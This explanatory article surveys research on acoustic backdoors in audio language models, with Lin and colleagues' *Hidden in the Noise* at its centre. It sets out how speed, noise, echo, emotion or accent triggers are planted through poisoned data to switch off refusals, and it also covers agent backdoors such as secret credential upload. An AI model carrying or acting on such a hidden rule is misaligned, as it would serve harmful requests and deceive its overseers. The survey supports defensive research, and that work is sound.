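# Acoustic backdoors in audio language models and how they bypass safety alignment

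## What are speech-capable language models, safety alignment and backdoors?

An audio language model is a language model that takes recorded sound directly as input and answers in text or speech. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. An acoustic backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through the training data or the model's parameters, that turns off this refusal when a recording has a certain acoustic property, such as a faster pace or a particular background noise, even though the words of the request stay the same. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted such rules in three openly available models. They present this as the first investigation of the problem in audio language models.

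Speech has become a common way to use AI. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced a new voice model for the service in July. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reports that an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached paying ChatGPT users in October and outside developers in November. Fortin and Schaeff (2026) introduced Google's counterpart, Gemini 3.8 Live, to developers in September in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*. ByteDance runs the voice feature of its Doubao assistant on a dedicated speech model, Seeduplex, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*.

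Research groups and companies also publish audio models. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens, including MOSS-Audio and BayLing-Duplex, with the latest from June 2026. Backdoor experiments need access to a model's training or parameters, so they use open models, mostly older ones. Lin and colleagues used Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, which date from 2024 and 2025.

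### From waveform to answer

Suppose someone asks aloud how to reset a router. The microphone produces a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second. An audio encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of speech, turns the list into a much shorter sequence of vectors. Each vector describes how a brief stretch of the recording sounds as well as which words it contains.

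The encoder's vectors do not fit the input space in which the language model represents words, so a small network, the connector, maps them into that space. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes several models layer by layer, including Qwen2-Audio, whose connector is a single linear map from vectors of 1,280 numbers to vectors of 4,096.

The system then joins the converted sound to the text prompt. If the recording yields 200 vectors and the prompt 30, the language model receives one sequence of 230 vectors, all of the same width. It uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. In Lin and colleagues' scheme, the vocabulary also contains codes for sound, so the same procedure can produce speech.

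Some models replace the continuous vectors with discrete audio tokens. A tokeniser matches each stretch of sound to an entry in a fixed codebook, which the language model then handles much like a word. Luo and colleagues see a trade-off, because the codebook may discard acoustic detail that matters for safety, while continuous vectors keep that detail but give an attacker more to exploit. Lin and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio as a discrete-token model, but Koduru and colleagues report that it has a continuous encoder with the linear connector just described. The second account is probably more reliable because it rests on direct inspection of the layers. This weakens any conclusion about the two designs drawn from the results of *Hidden in the Noise*.

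The parts of a speech-capable language model are usually trained separately. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) combined a speech encoder, WavLM, with a small text model, TinyLlama, both of which other groups had already trained, and trained a new connector between them. Developers routinely reuse components this way, and a component may already have a fault when they adopt it.

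### What a transcript leaves out

Earlier voice assistants instead used a cascaded system, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a text-only language model. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, with a third model to speak the answer. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this sequence added delay and ignored cues such as tone and pacing. 吕 also lists emotion and background noise among the information lost. A plain transcript also doesn't record what the speaker's voice sounds like.

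This loss gives a cascade some protection against hidden rules that depend on, for example, pace. If the recogniser correctly transcribes a slow and a fast reading of the same request, the text model receives identical input, so pace cannot determine whether it refuses or answers. An attacker would have to tamper with the recogniser itself or find a sound that distorts the transcript predictably.

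Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a measure of what the transcript loses. His "acoustic surplus" for a task is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct output, and I the mutual information, meaning how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For sorting news items by topic the surplus is close to zero, because the words settle the matter. For sarcasm it is larger. A backdoor that responds to pace creates a surplus on purpose: the output now depends on something in A that T does not contain.

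In ordinary use, audio language models often behave as if they had only the transcript. Billa compared Ultravox, an audio language model, with a cascade that contained the same underlying text model. Their agreement on news topics, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for identical decisions, 0 for agreement no better than chance), was 0.93. Agreement fell to 0.52 on recognising emotion in television dialogue, but direct access to the sound did not improve accuracy. Billa's strongest cascade labelled 51.8% of the lines correctly, compared with 30.2% to 43.6% for the three open audio models. *AzeroS* (2026) found that direct models did better than cascades on AIR-Bench, a benchmark where tone and speaking style count, but worse on VoiceBench, a test of spoken instructions. The advantage of direct audio input evidently depends a good deal on the task and the model.

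A model can encode tone internally even when it makes little use of it in its output. Koduru and colleagues took recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles and trained simple classifiers to recognise the style from a model's internal vectors. The classifiers were right 82% to 85% of the time in the late layers of the encoder, compared with 14.3% for guessing, and still 78% to 81% of the time after the connector in the two Qwen models. But when the researchers asked the models to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio was right in only 19.7% of cases and Qwen2.5-Omni in 53.7%. The internal figures matter more to an attacker, because once information about speaking style reaches the language model, poisoned training can teach the model to act on it.

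### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers later train it to refuse harmful ones. In safety fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the methods that strengthen a model's guardrails.

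Safety alignment, the usual term for this training, has to prevent two kinds of error. Luo and colleagues distinguish under-refusal, where a model answers a harmful request, from over-refusal, where it rejects a harmless one. A model that refused every request would never under-refuse, but it would be useless.

Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour. It uses the same parameters that let the model translate or summarise, and the network has no separate component that inspects requests and blocks harmful ones. Training makes refusal the most probable answer to a harmful request, and more training can make a different answer more probable, either for harmful requests in general or only for those that share some feature.

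Commercial services place checks around the model. OpenAI states in the GPT-Live system card that it trained the voice models to respond safely, and that further safeguards check inputs and outputs during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a response. A backdoor in the voice model would not remove these outer checks, but they help only when they detect that the content is unsafe. GPT-Live also passes harder questions to another model, which handles them under its own safety training.

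### What a backdoor is

A backdoor uses the same capacity to learn. Write M for the model, x for an input, t for the trigger and ⊕ for the operation that combines them. In slightly simplified form, Lin and colleagues define a backdoored model by two conditions:

M(x) = normal output, for every ordinary input x

M(x ⊕ t) = payload, for every input x that the attacker targets

In the safety case, x is a spoken harmful request, the normal output is a refusal, and the payload is a compliant answer. The symbol ⊕ can mean adding a signal to the recording, such as traffic noise, or transforming the whole recording, such as by speeding it up. The attacker can establish the rule by altering training examples or by changing the parameters directly.

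The first condition makes a backdoor hard to notice, because the model behaves normally on ordinary recordings and may pass every test a developer runs with them. The conditions describe the attacker's ideal. Real backdoored models meet each condition only part of the time, so experimenters have to measure how often.

The idea of a backdoor comes from image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2019), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier that worked normally on ordinary signs but labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it.

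Researchers later applied the method to sound, using triggers such as faint noise or tiny changes in volume. Lin and colleagues point out that those attacks targeted classifiers that recognise spoken keywords, and could at most change a label. An audio language model writes free text, so a backdoor's payload can be a full set of instructions.

### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a training set contains 100 recorded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. An attacker speeds up five of the recordings and replaces their refusals with compliant answers. After training, a tester plays the model 100 new harmful requests, each in three versions: at an ordinary pace, artificially sped up, and read by people who naturally talk fast.

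| Measure | What the tester counts | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Training examples that the attacker altered | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Clean refusal rate | Refusals at an ordinary pace | 96 of 100, or 96% |
| Attack success rate | Compliant answers to the sped-up versions | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False activation | Compliant answers to the natural fast talkers | 20 of 100, or 20% |

An attacker wants a low poisoning rate because a few altered examples are easier to slip in and harder to find. The rate depends on which data is counted. Lin and colleagues altered 5% of the training portion of AudioSafe, their collection of 2,000 items across nine types of risk. They then added 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve the model's general abilities, so the poisoned share of all the data used in that training was below 5%.

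Detecting a backdoor requires both the clean refusal rate and the attack success rate, because only a gap between the model's behaviour with and without the trigger reveals one. A model that answers every harmful request has an attack success rate of 100% but no backdoor, since the trigger makes no difference. In the toy example, 90 sped-up requests succeed, compared with four ordinary ones.

False activation means that the payload appears without the intended trigger. The four ordinary requests that the toy model answered may be false activations, or the model may have answered them even before the attack. Running them through the original model would show which. A different weakness is that the rule responds to fast talkers, whose recordings nobody edited. A tester who used only ordinary voices would have recorded a reassuring 96% and missed this. Lin and colleagues report the clean refusal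 rate, which they call "clean accuracy", but do not measure false activation separately.

Many papers abbreviate attack success rate to ASR, which in speech research already stands for automatic speech recognition. Fortier and colleagues use "attack effectiveness rate" instead. Their attacks change transcripts and guesses about a speaker's emotion, age or gender, but not refusals. They judge how well a backdoor stays hidden by checking whether the poisoned model still performs these tasks normally on clean recordings, so their percentages cannot be used as a clean refusal rate.

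### Backdoors and jailbreaks

A jailbreak also makes a model answer a request it should refuse, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker changes only the input, for instance through role-play, rewording or specially computed noise. A backdoor requires someone to tamper with the training data or the parameters first. After that, the input can be plain, and anyone whose recording contains the trigger may receive the payload, even if they don't know the backdoor exists.

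Jailbreaks and backdoors are easy to confuse when the input is sound. Luo and colleagues cite work on the Multi-AudioJail attack, in which changing the emotion, accent or speaker characteristics was enough to change what an audio model refuses. The same angry tone could therefore be a jailbreak against one model and a backdoor trigger in another. Published classifications also mix the two. Luo and colleagues discuss *Hidden in the Noise* under jailbreaks, although their taxonomy has a class for training-time attacks, and Li and colleagues count limited retraining on a few poisoned examples as a jailbreak method.

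To tell whether the tampering or the sound alone caused a harmful answer, a tester can play the same recording to the model before and after the tampering. If the original model refuses and the tampered one complies, the tampering made the difference. If both comply, the sound alone was enough. The attack success rate in *Hidden in the Noise* includes every harmful answer to a triggered recording, even when the untampered model would have answered the request anyway.

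## Which properties of sound can act as a trigger?

A property of sound can act as a trigger only if the audio encoder passes it on to the language model. Lin and colleagues call their triggers "latent acoustic patterns", meaning that the encoder's vectors contain the property but the words of the request do not. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the speaker's identity, which a speech model represents but a transcript leaves out. A latent property may be easy to hear, like a car horn or an angry voice. But a sound that the microphone or software removes before the recording reaches the encoder cannot be latent, even if it was loud in the room.

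Researchers have not settled on one classification of triggers. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) divide them into "perturbation" triggers, which disturb the signal, and "component" triggers, which alter an element of speech such as pitch, timbre or rhythm. They put pitch shifting in both classes, depending on which earlier attack used it. In *STEP*, a paper on detecting backdoors, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish additive patterns, transformations of the whole signal and "semantic" modifications. This division is more useful because it is based on whether the attacker adds a sound, processes the entire recording or changes how the person speaks. A filter may be able to remove an added sound such as a car horn, but faster speech contains no separate sound to remove.

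### Added sounds

An attacker can lay a second sound over the speech. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, write the mixture as

s + α · t

where s is the waveform of the speech, t the waveform of the trigger and α the trigger's strength. Each reading in the new recording is the sum of a speech reading and a scaled trigger reading.

On its own, α does not tell how prominent the trigger is, because the two recordings may differ in loudness to begin with. The signal-to-noise ratio takes this into account:

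SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the added sound)

At 10 dB, the added sound has a tenth of the speech's power and about 0.32 (√0.1) of its amplitude, because power grows with the square of amplitude. At 0 dB, the two are equal. If a recording of rain has four times the power of the speech, the attacker has to scale its amplitude by a factor α of about 0.16 to reach 10 dB, since 4 × 0.16² is roughly 0.1. If the rain is only as powerful as the speech, the same α gives about 16 dB. This makes the results of Xin and colleagues hard to compare with others. They report attack success rates above 85% for an α of 0.1 and close to 100% for 0.8, but neither value can be converted to decibels without knowing the power of both recordings.

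Some early attacks on speech classifiers used sounds that people cannot hear. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) added a 21 kHz tone to recordings of single spoken words and relabelled them all as one target word. The attack success rate could reach almost 100% with fewer than 1% of the training examples altered.

This trigger needs a high sampling rate, because a digital recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. At the usual 16 kHz, the limit is 8 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues had to convert their data to 44.1 kHz to include the tone. Xin and colleagues tried a 21 kHz tone on spoken keywords and reached an attack success rate of only 14.6% on one network and 2.5% on another, while rain, a whistle and a bird call all exceeded 96%. They attribute the tone's low success rates to the data's 16 kHz sampling rate. Their own description of the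 data gives the rate as 44.1 kHz, but Koffas and colleagues confirm that the dataset uses 16 kHz.

Ultrasound can still act as a trigger at low sampling rates, because a microphone can convert it into sound at lower frequencies. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) describes an attack by Zheng and colleagues that exploits this. The poisoned training examples contain the sound that the microphone would produce, and the attacker later plays the ultrasonic version.

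Other researchers chose sounds that people hear and ignore. Shi and colleagues (2022) generated triggers shorter than a second that imitate footsteps, engines or birdsong. They moved the trigger to a different place in each pass through the training data so that its timing relative to the speech would not matter. Xin and colleagues used ordinary recordings of rain, whistles and birds as triggers. They also recorded people speaking while cicadas sang outside, and the attack success rate remained high with the background unedited.

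Bartolini and colleagues attacked a full speech recogniser rather than a classifier. They used the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper, adapted to spoken instructions for a robotic vehicle. They altered examples by adding a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift alarm or the sound of a hydraulic lift before or after the speech, and a phrase such as "turn left" to the transcript. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model transcribed the phrase for about 90% of recordings that combined speech with the trigger, although nobody had said it. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point. Such a backdoor would also affect a cascaded system, because the false words appear in the transcript.

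The hydraulic lift was the exception, barely reaching 60% when played alone. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that it resembled the factory noise they had mixed into the clean training examples to make the recogniser robust. If so, a trigger has to be distinct from the sounds a model has learned to ignore. Their attack also differs from the mixing formula because it places the trigger before or after the speech, where the speech cannot mask it.

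A trigger at normal frequencies can be inaudible too, if other sounds cover it. The triggers in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) lie within the range of ordinary phone and laptop loudspeakers. They stay more than 3.54 dB below the background noise, at most 44% of its power. The attack success rate was above 98% for digital files and 81% for sound played through the air.

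The newest variant uses added speech as the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) generated a short snippet with a text-to-speech system and mixed it in at low energy near the end of an utterance. They trained emotion classifiers to label any recording with the snippet as angry. Because the snippet is speech, a filter that removes only non-speech sounds would probably not remove it. The paper claims success at "low poisoning ratios", but the lowest rate in its experiments is 10%, well above what Koffas or Bartolini needed.

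### Changes to the whole recording

An attacker can also process the entire recording, so that the trigger has no beginning or end within it.

Loudness is the simplest case. Doubling every reading doubles the amplitude and raises the level by about 6 dB. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, ruled out loudness as a trigger because it varies too little to carry enough information. Huang, Xie and Zhang also rescale every recording to a common amplitude range before training, as many speech systems do, which would undo a uniform change in volume. Lin and colleagues mistakenly cite the papers by Koffas and Cai as evidence that faint white noise and tiny changes in volume work as triggers. Koffas's paper used an ultrasonic tone, and Cai's used pitch and timbre.

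Cai and colleagues made a trigger by raising the pitch of the whole recording and then inserting a short high-pitched signal at its loudest point. Raising a voice by n semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(n/12), so four semitones turn a 200 Hz voice into one of about 252 Hz. The loud sound makes the inserted signal harder to hear, an effect called masking, and the raised pitch also makes the signal less conspicuous. If a defender filters out the signal, the raised pitch remains.

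Changing the pace without changing the pitch takes more work, because playing a recording 25% faster also raises its pitch by almost four semitones. Time-stretching avoids this by cutting the recording into short overlapping frames and changing the spacing between them. If the software takes a frame every 10 milliseconds and puts one back every 8, a four-second recording shrinks to 3.2 seconds. The pitch stays the same because the waveform inside each frame keeps its shape. According to *Pmeta-TLA*, Yao and colleagues had already used squeezed and stretched speech against speech classifiers, so the speed trigger of Lin and colleagues has a direct predecessor.

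Room echo changes a recording in a different way. A microphone receives the voice directly and then again, weaker and later, from the walls, floor and furniture. The room's impulse response, h, lists the strength and delay of all these arrivals. The recording is the convolution of h with the speech x:

y[n] = Σₖ h[k] · x[n − k]

A room might produce a single echo that is half as strong as the direct sound and arrives 20 milliseconds later. At 16,000 readings per second, the delay is 320 readings, and the formula becomes y[n] = x[n] + 0.5 · x[n − 320]. The echo is still an added sound, but it is a delayed copy of the speech, so it changes with every word and gives a listener or filter no fixed sound to find.

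Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, used the echo of a particular room as the trigger. Their method, TrojanRoom, estimates the room's impulse response from its dimensions, its wall materials and the positions of speaker and microphone, then adds simulated echoes to the poisoned training examples. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by speaking in that room. Since everyone else's voice picks up the same echo, they tied the backdoor to one command or one speaker, and other people's speech did not set it off. In other rooms with similar dimensions and walls, the attack success rate for spoken commands fell to between 37% and 69%, and in dissimilar rooms it was mostly lower still. Rearranging all the furniture also caused a large drop.

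### Properties of the speech itself

The third family consists of features of a speaker's voice: timbre, emotion and accent. No short formula describes them, because they change many aspects of the sound at once and affect each word differently. To use one as a trigger, an attacker needs recordings of people who speak that way or software that can imitate them.

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. In a second attack, Cai and colleagues used a neural network to convert training recordings into another person's voice and linked that voice to a target label. Planting several such backdoors in one classifier was harder because many voices resemble each other. The model has trouble learning which voice belongs to which label, and a similar voice can falsely activate a backdoor. They therefore computed a numerical profile of each available voice and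 picked the voices whose profiles were farthest apart. *Pmeta-TLA* converts only a section of each utterance, because speaker-verification software may detect a change to the whole voice.

An attacker can use emotion as a trigger without editing any sound if suitable recordings already exist. *EmoBack* (2024) describes an attack on speaker identification that uses datasets labelled by speaker and emotion. For example, to make the model identify angry speech as speaker 12, the attacker first deletes speaker 12's own angry recordings so that they are not used in training. The attacker then relabels some of the other speakers' angry recordings as speaker 12, leaving the audio unchanged.

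Lin and colleagues added accent as a trigger and applied acoustic triggers to a model's refusals. Krčo and colleagues demonstrated that a particular person's identity can also act as a trigger, in which case the attacker does not have to be present when the backdoor activates.

### Audibility, microphones and chance

Only a few experiments compare several kinds of trigger under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to pick out poisoned recordings after hearing examples. The volunteers flagged 87% of recordings with a burst of background noise, 77% of those with a 1 kHz tone, 74% of those with a specially computed disturbance, 50% of those with ultrasound and 22% of those with room echo. They may have flagged half of the ultrasound recordings, despite the tone being inaudible, because they heard a slight click like the one Koffas and colleagues noticed when their tone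 started at high volume. They may also have been guessing, since three quarters of the test items were poisoned and the results table has no row for clean recordings. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages.

The test was also fairly narrow, because its volunteers knew that some recordings contained a trigger. People hear rain, traffic and irritated voices all the time without suspecting anything, so a trigger can be clearly audible and still attract no attention.

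A trigger played aloud must also work after the loudspeaker, echoes, background noise and microphone have altered the sound. When Koffas and colleagues played their tone to a phone, the backdoor worked only in silence, because speech drowned the tone out. It worked from up to a metre away with home cinema speakers, but with a laptop only when the phone was right beside it. In Chen and colleagues' physical tests, the 1 kHz tone and the ultrasound lost much of their effect, and the computed disturbance succeeded in 35% to 98% of cases, depending on the system. The echo succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases, because the room itself creates this trigger. The burst of noise also worked well, but two of the six poisoned models became noticeably less accurate on clean recordings.

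Pace, pitch and emotion should be fairly robust triggers, because air and microphones hardly alter the timing or pitch of a voice. Loudness should be the least reliable, because a model that responded to volume would also respond to the speaker's distance from the microphone. In open space, doubling that distance lowers the level by about 6 dB, as much as deliberately halving the amplitude would.

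The triggers that best survive transmission also tend to occur by chance. Fast or angry speech is common, whereas a 21 kHz tone is rare in most homes. According to Xin and colleagues, a frequent sound such as rain activates the backdoor easily but makes discovery more likely, while a rare sound such as thunder activates it less easily but makes discovery less likely. Bartolini and colleagues point out that accidental activation helps an attacker who wants disruption, since the victims would struggle to explain the malfunction.

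The effect of an accidental trigger depends on the payload. People will notice if a car horn makes a robot turn left, but a backdoor that switches off refusals has a visible effect only when the recording contains both the trigger and a harmful request. If the trigger is fast speech, a fast talker who asks about the weather still gets a normal answer, so frequent accidental triggers could go unnoticed for a long time.

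### The five triggers in *Hidden in the Noise*

Lin and colleagues chose triggers from all three families but sorted them into only two classes, "modification-based" and "additive".

| Trigger | Definition by Lin and colleagues | Their class | Closest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time-stretching by a factor β | Modification | Whole recording |
| Volume | α · A(t) | Modification | Whole recording |
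| Accent | A transformation of pronunciation and speech melody towards a target accent | Modification | Speech itself |
| Noise | A(t) + λ · N(t), where N is an environmental sound | Additive | Added sound |
| Emotion | A(t) + λ · N(t), where N is an "emotional signature" | Additive | Speech itself |

The paper gives traffic and fragments of conversation as examples of noise and calls this trigger "perceptible", so "hidden" in its title does not mean inaudible. Volume rarely worked as a trigger, as Cai and colleagues' reasoning would suggest.

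Lin and colleagues' definition of the speed trigger contradicts itself. They state that a β above 1 makes speech faster, but they also set the spacing at which the software lays frames down to β times the spacing at which it took them, which would make speech slower. With a β of 1.25, frames taken every 10 milliseconds would be laid down every 12.5, and a four-second recording would last five seconds. For β to be a speed factor, the original spacing would have to be divided by β. Their main equation does not resolve the contradiction, because it contains only the original spacing.

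The most likely explanation is an error in the notation, since a speed factor above 1 normally means faster speech. The attack success rate is valid either way, because the model learned whatever change the experimenters applied. But anyone testing for false activation needs to know the direction of the change to decide whether to recruit fast or slow talkers.

Classifying emotion as an added signal is a bigger problem. An angry reading of a sentence differs from a calm one in its melody, timing, emphasis and voice quality. One can always subtract the calm recording from the angry one and call the difference an added signal, but that difference would change with every sentence. It would also be about as strong as the speech itself, because the two readings do not line up in time, whereas Lin and colleagues describe a "low-amplitude signal". Taken literally, their formula fits laughter or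 sobbing laid over a neutral voice, which would be a different trigger from emotional speech.

A defence test in *Hidden in the Noise* suggests that emotion did not behave like an added sound. A filter that removes non-speech sound disabled the noise trigger in all three models but left the emotion trigger almost intact in two of them. *EmoBack* likewise treats emotion as part of how a person speaks. The printed formula in *Hidden in the Noise* is therefore a poor guide to what its models learned to recognise, and the recordings are a better starting point for repeating the emotion experiment.

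## How could a backdoor get into a model, and who would gain from it?

A sound can act as a trigger only after someone has trained the model to link it to the payload. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies altered examples and the victim trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model. An attacker who controls the training can test the result and try again until the backdoor works. An attacker who only supplies data may get a single attempt and may not know what else the training set contains.

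### What the attacker controls

An attacker who poisons training data usually needs to control the answers as well as the recordings, because the attacker has to replace the refusals, as Lin and colleagues did. A contractor who delivers recordings already paired with answers could do this, but a volunteer who donates fast or angry speech to a public collection could not do it alone, because somebody else writes the answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how feasible this is than about poisoning the public web.

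Lin and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model and to some of the training data. This attacker can alter the parameters directly but cannot choose the model's structure or its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The limit on the loss function is odd, since anyone who can rewrite the parameters could also retrain the model with a different one. The experiment needed only altered recordings and answers, so a contractor who supplies training data but has no access to the model might achieve the same result. But they ran the training themselves on a small dataset, and a developer might mix the contractor's examples with far more data.

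Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, count this as one of four kinds of access an attacker could have. The others are changing the training data, editing the parameters, and publishing an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that other people merge into their model. A customer of a fine-tuning service never sees the parameters but chooses every example. If that customer plants a backdoor, the users of the customer's product are at risk.

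A backdoor can also enter through prompt learning, in which a provider trains a few vectors that steer a model towards a task, and users load them without changing the model's parameters. These "prompts" are lists of numbers rather than written instructions. In *TrojanWave*, Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025) consider a provider who sells or publishes poisoned vectors. They left the audio model PENGI unchanged and trained vectors for 11 classification tasks, such as recognising emotions, instruments and street sounds, with 5% of the examples poisoned. On average, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 93.19% of recordings with the trigger, while its accuracy on clean recordings fell from 76.20% to 73.42%.

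The trigger in *TrojanWave* combines an added signal with small changes to the strength of individual frequencies. Each part alone succeeded in only about 39% of cases. The frequency changes apply to the spectrogram, the time-and-frequency picture of the sound that the model computes, so an attacker would probably have to edit the digital recording rather than play a sound in the room. The added signal can last for half the recording and reach a fifth of the maximum possible amplitude. At that limit, it would be easy to hear in a quiet clip, although Hanif and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible.

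*TrojanWave* makes a classifier choose a wrong label from a fixed list, and Hanif and colleagues state that they did not test models that generate text or speech. Their results therefore support the idea that a purchased prompt can contain a hidden rule, but do not show whether such a prompt could stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

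Experiments on text models suggest that mixing a contractor's poisoned recordings with a much larger clean collection often does not weaken their effect.

Souly and colleagues trained text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The effect was similar across sizes even though the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

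Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open text model, on three kinds of example: harmless requests with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger phrase with compliant answers. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

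One plausible reason is that a clean example without the trigger gives the model no evidence against the hidden rule. Clean data can even strengthen the rule. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a text model to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that all mentioned a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 normal lists requested by other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

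They explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, a is how strongly the model associates the hidden trait with the task, and b is how strongly it associates the trait with the trigger. The two kinds of data impose these conditions:

a + b = 1 (poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger)

a = 0 (clean examples, which contain only the task)

Poisoned examples alone do not determine whether the model links the trait to the task or to the trigger, a mention of Michael, and training tends to favour the task. The model then shows no sign of the trait when someone mentions Michael in an unrelated conversation. Clean examples push the model to link the trait to the trigger instead. A dataset for a refusal backdoor has a similar structure. It pairs harmful requests at an ordinary pace with refusals, so a faster pace distinguishes the requests that receive compliant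 answers. Clarke and colleagues tested text models and a small image classifier, so applying their findings to sound is an inference.

The number of examples needed also varies a great deal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a text-based software agent 161 times to secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when these made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

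A backdoor planted early must also survive the developer's later training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the web text used to train a model from scratch, then trained the model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, this worked for only 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if one of 32 attempts produced the command. With about 500,000 documents, the rate was 20% for that trigger and 92.7% for an ordinary-looking file path. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to make it take a specific action after further training.

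The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted text favouring one of two competing names into public discussions in the training data. After clean instruction training, their smallest model retained about 40% of the resulting bias, while the two largest retained less than 15%. A bias towards a name is a very different payload from a command, so neither trend can be reliably extended to audio models.

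The audio experiments do not separate the effect of the number of poisoned recordings from the effect of their share of the training data. Lin and colleagues altered 5% of AudioSafe's training portion, or at most 100 recordings. They report that speed and emotion still worked as triggers at 3%, or at most 60 recordings. But lowering the share in a dataset of fixed size also lowers the number. Huang and colleagues' experiments on emotion classifiers have the same problem. A higher poisoning rate made their attack more successful, but very high rates also reduced accuracy on clean recordings. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned recordings fixed, at 60 for example, and add increasing numbers of clean ones.

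The result could be different for audio than for text, because clean audio may contain the trigger by chance. A rare string of characters almost never occurs in ordinary documents, but a large collection of spoken requests will include people who talk fast. If some of them make harmful requests and the paired answers are refusals, those examples contradict the attacker's rule. More clean data could then weaken a backdoor triggered by fast speech but not one triggered by an unusual sound.

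### Publishing a poisoned encoder

In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) tested what could happen if developers reused a tampered audio encoder. An acoustic foundation model is an encoder trained on large amounts of speech without transcripts, which developers adapt to tasks such as transcription or checking a speaker's identity. In the paper's attack, FAB, the attacker downloads a clean encoder, plants a backdoor and publishes the altered version. A developer then adapts it to a task unknown to the attacker. Once the product is in use, the attacker plays a sound near its microphone to trigger the backdoor.

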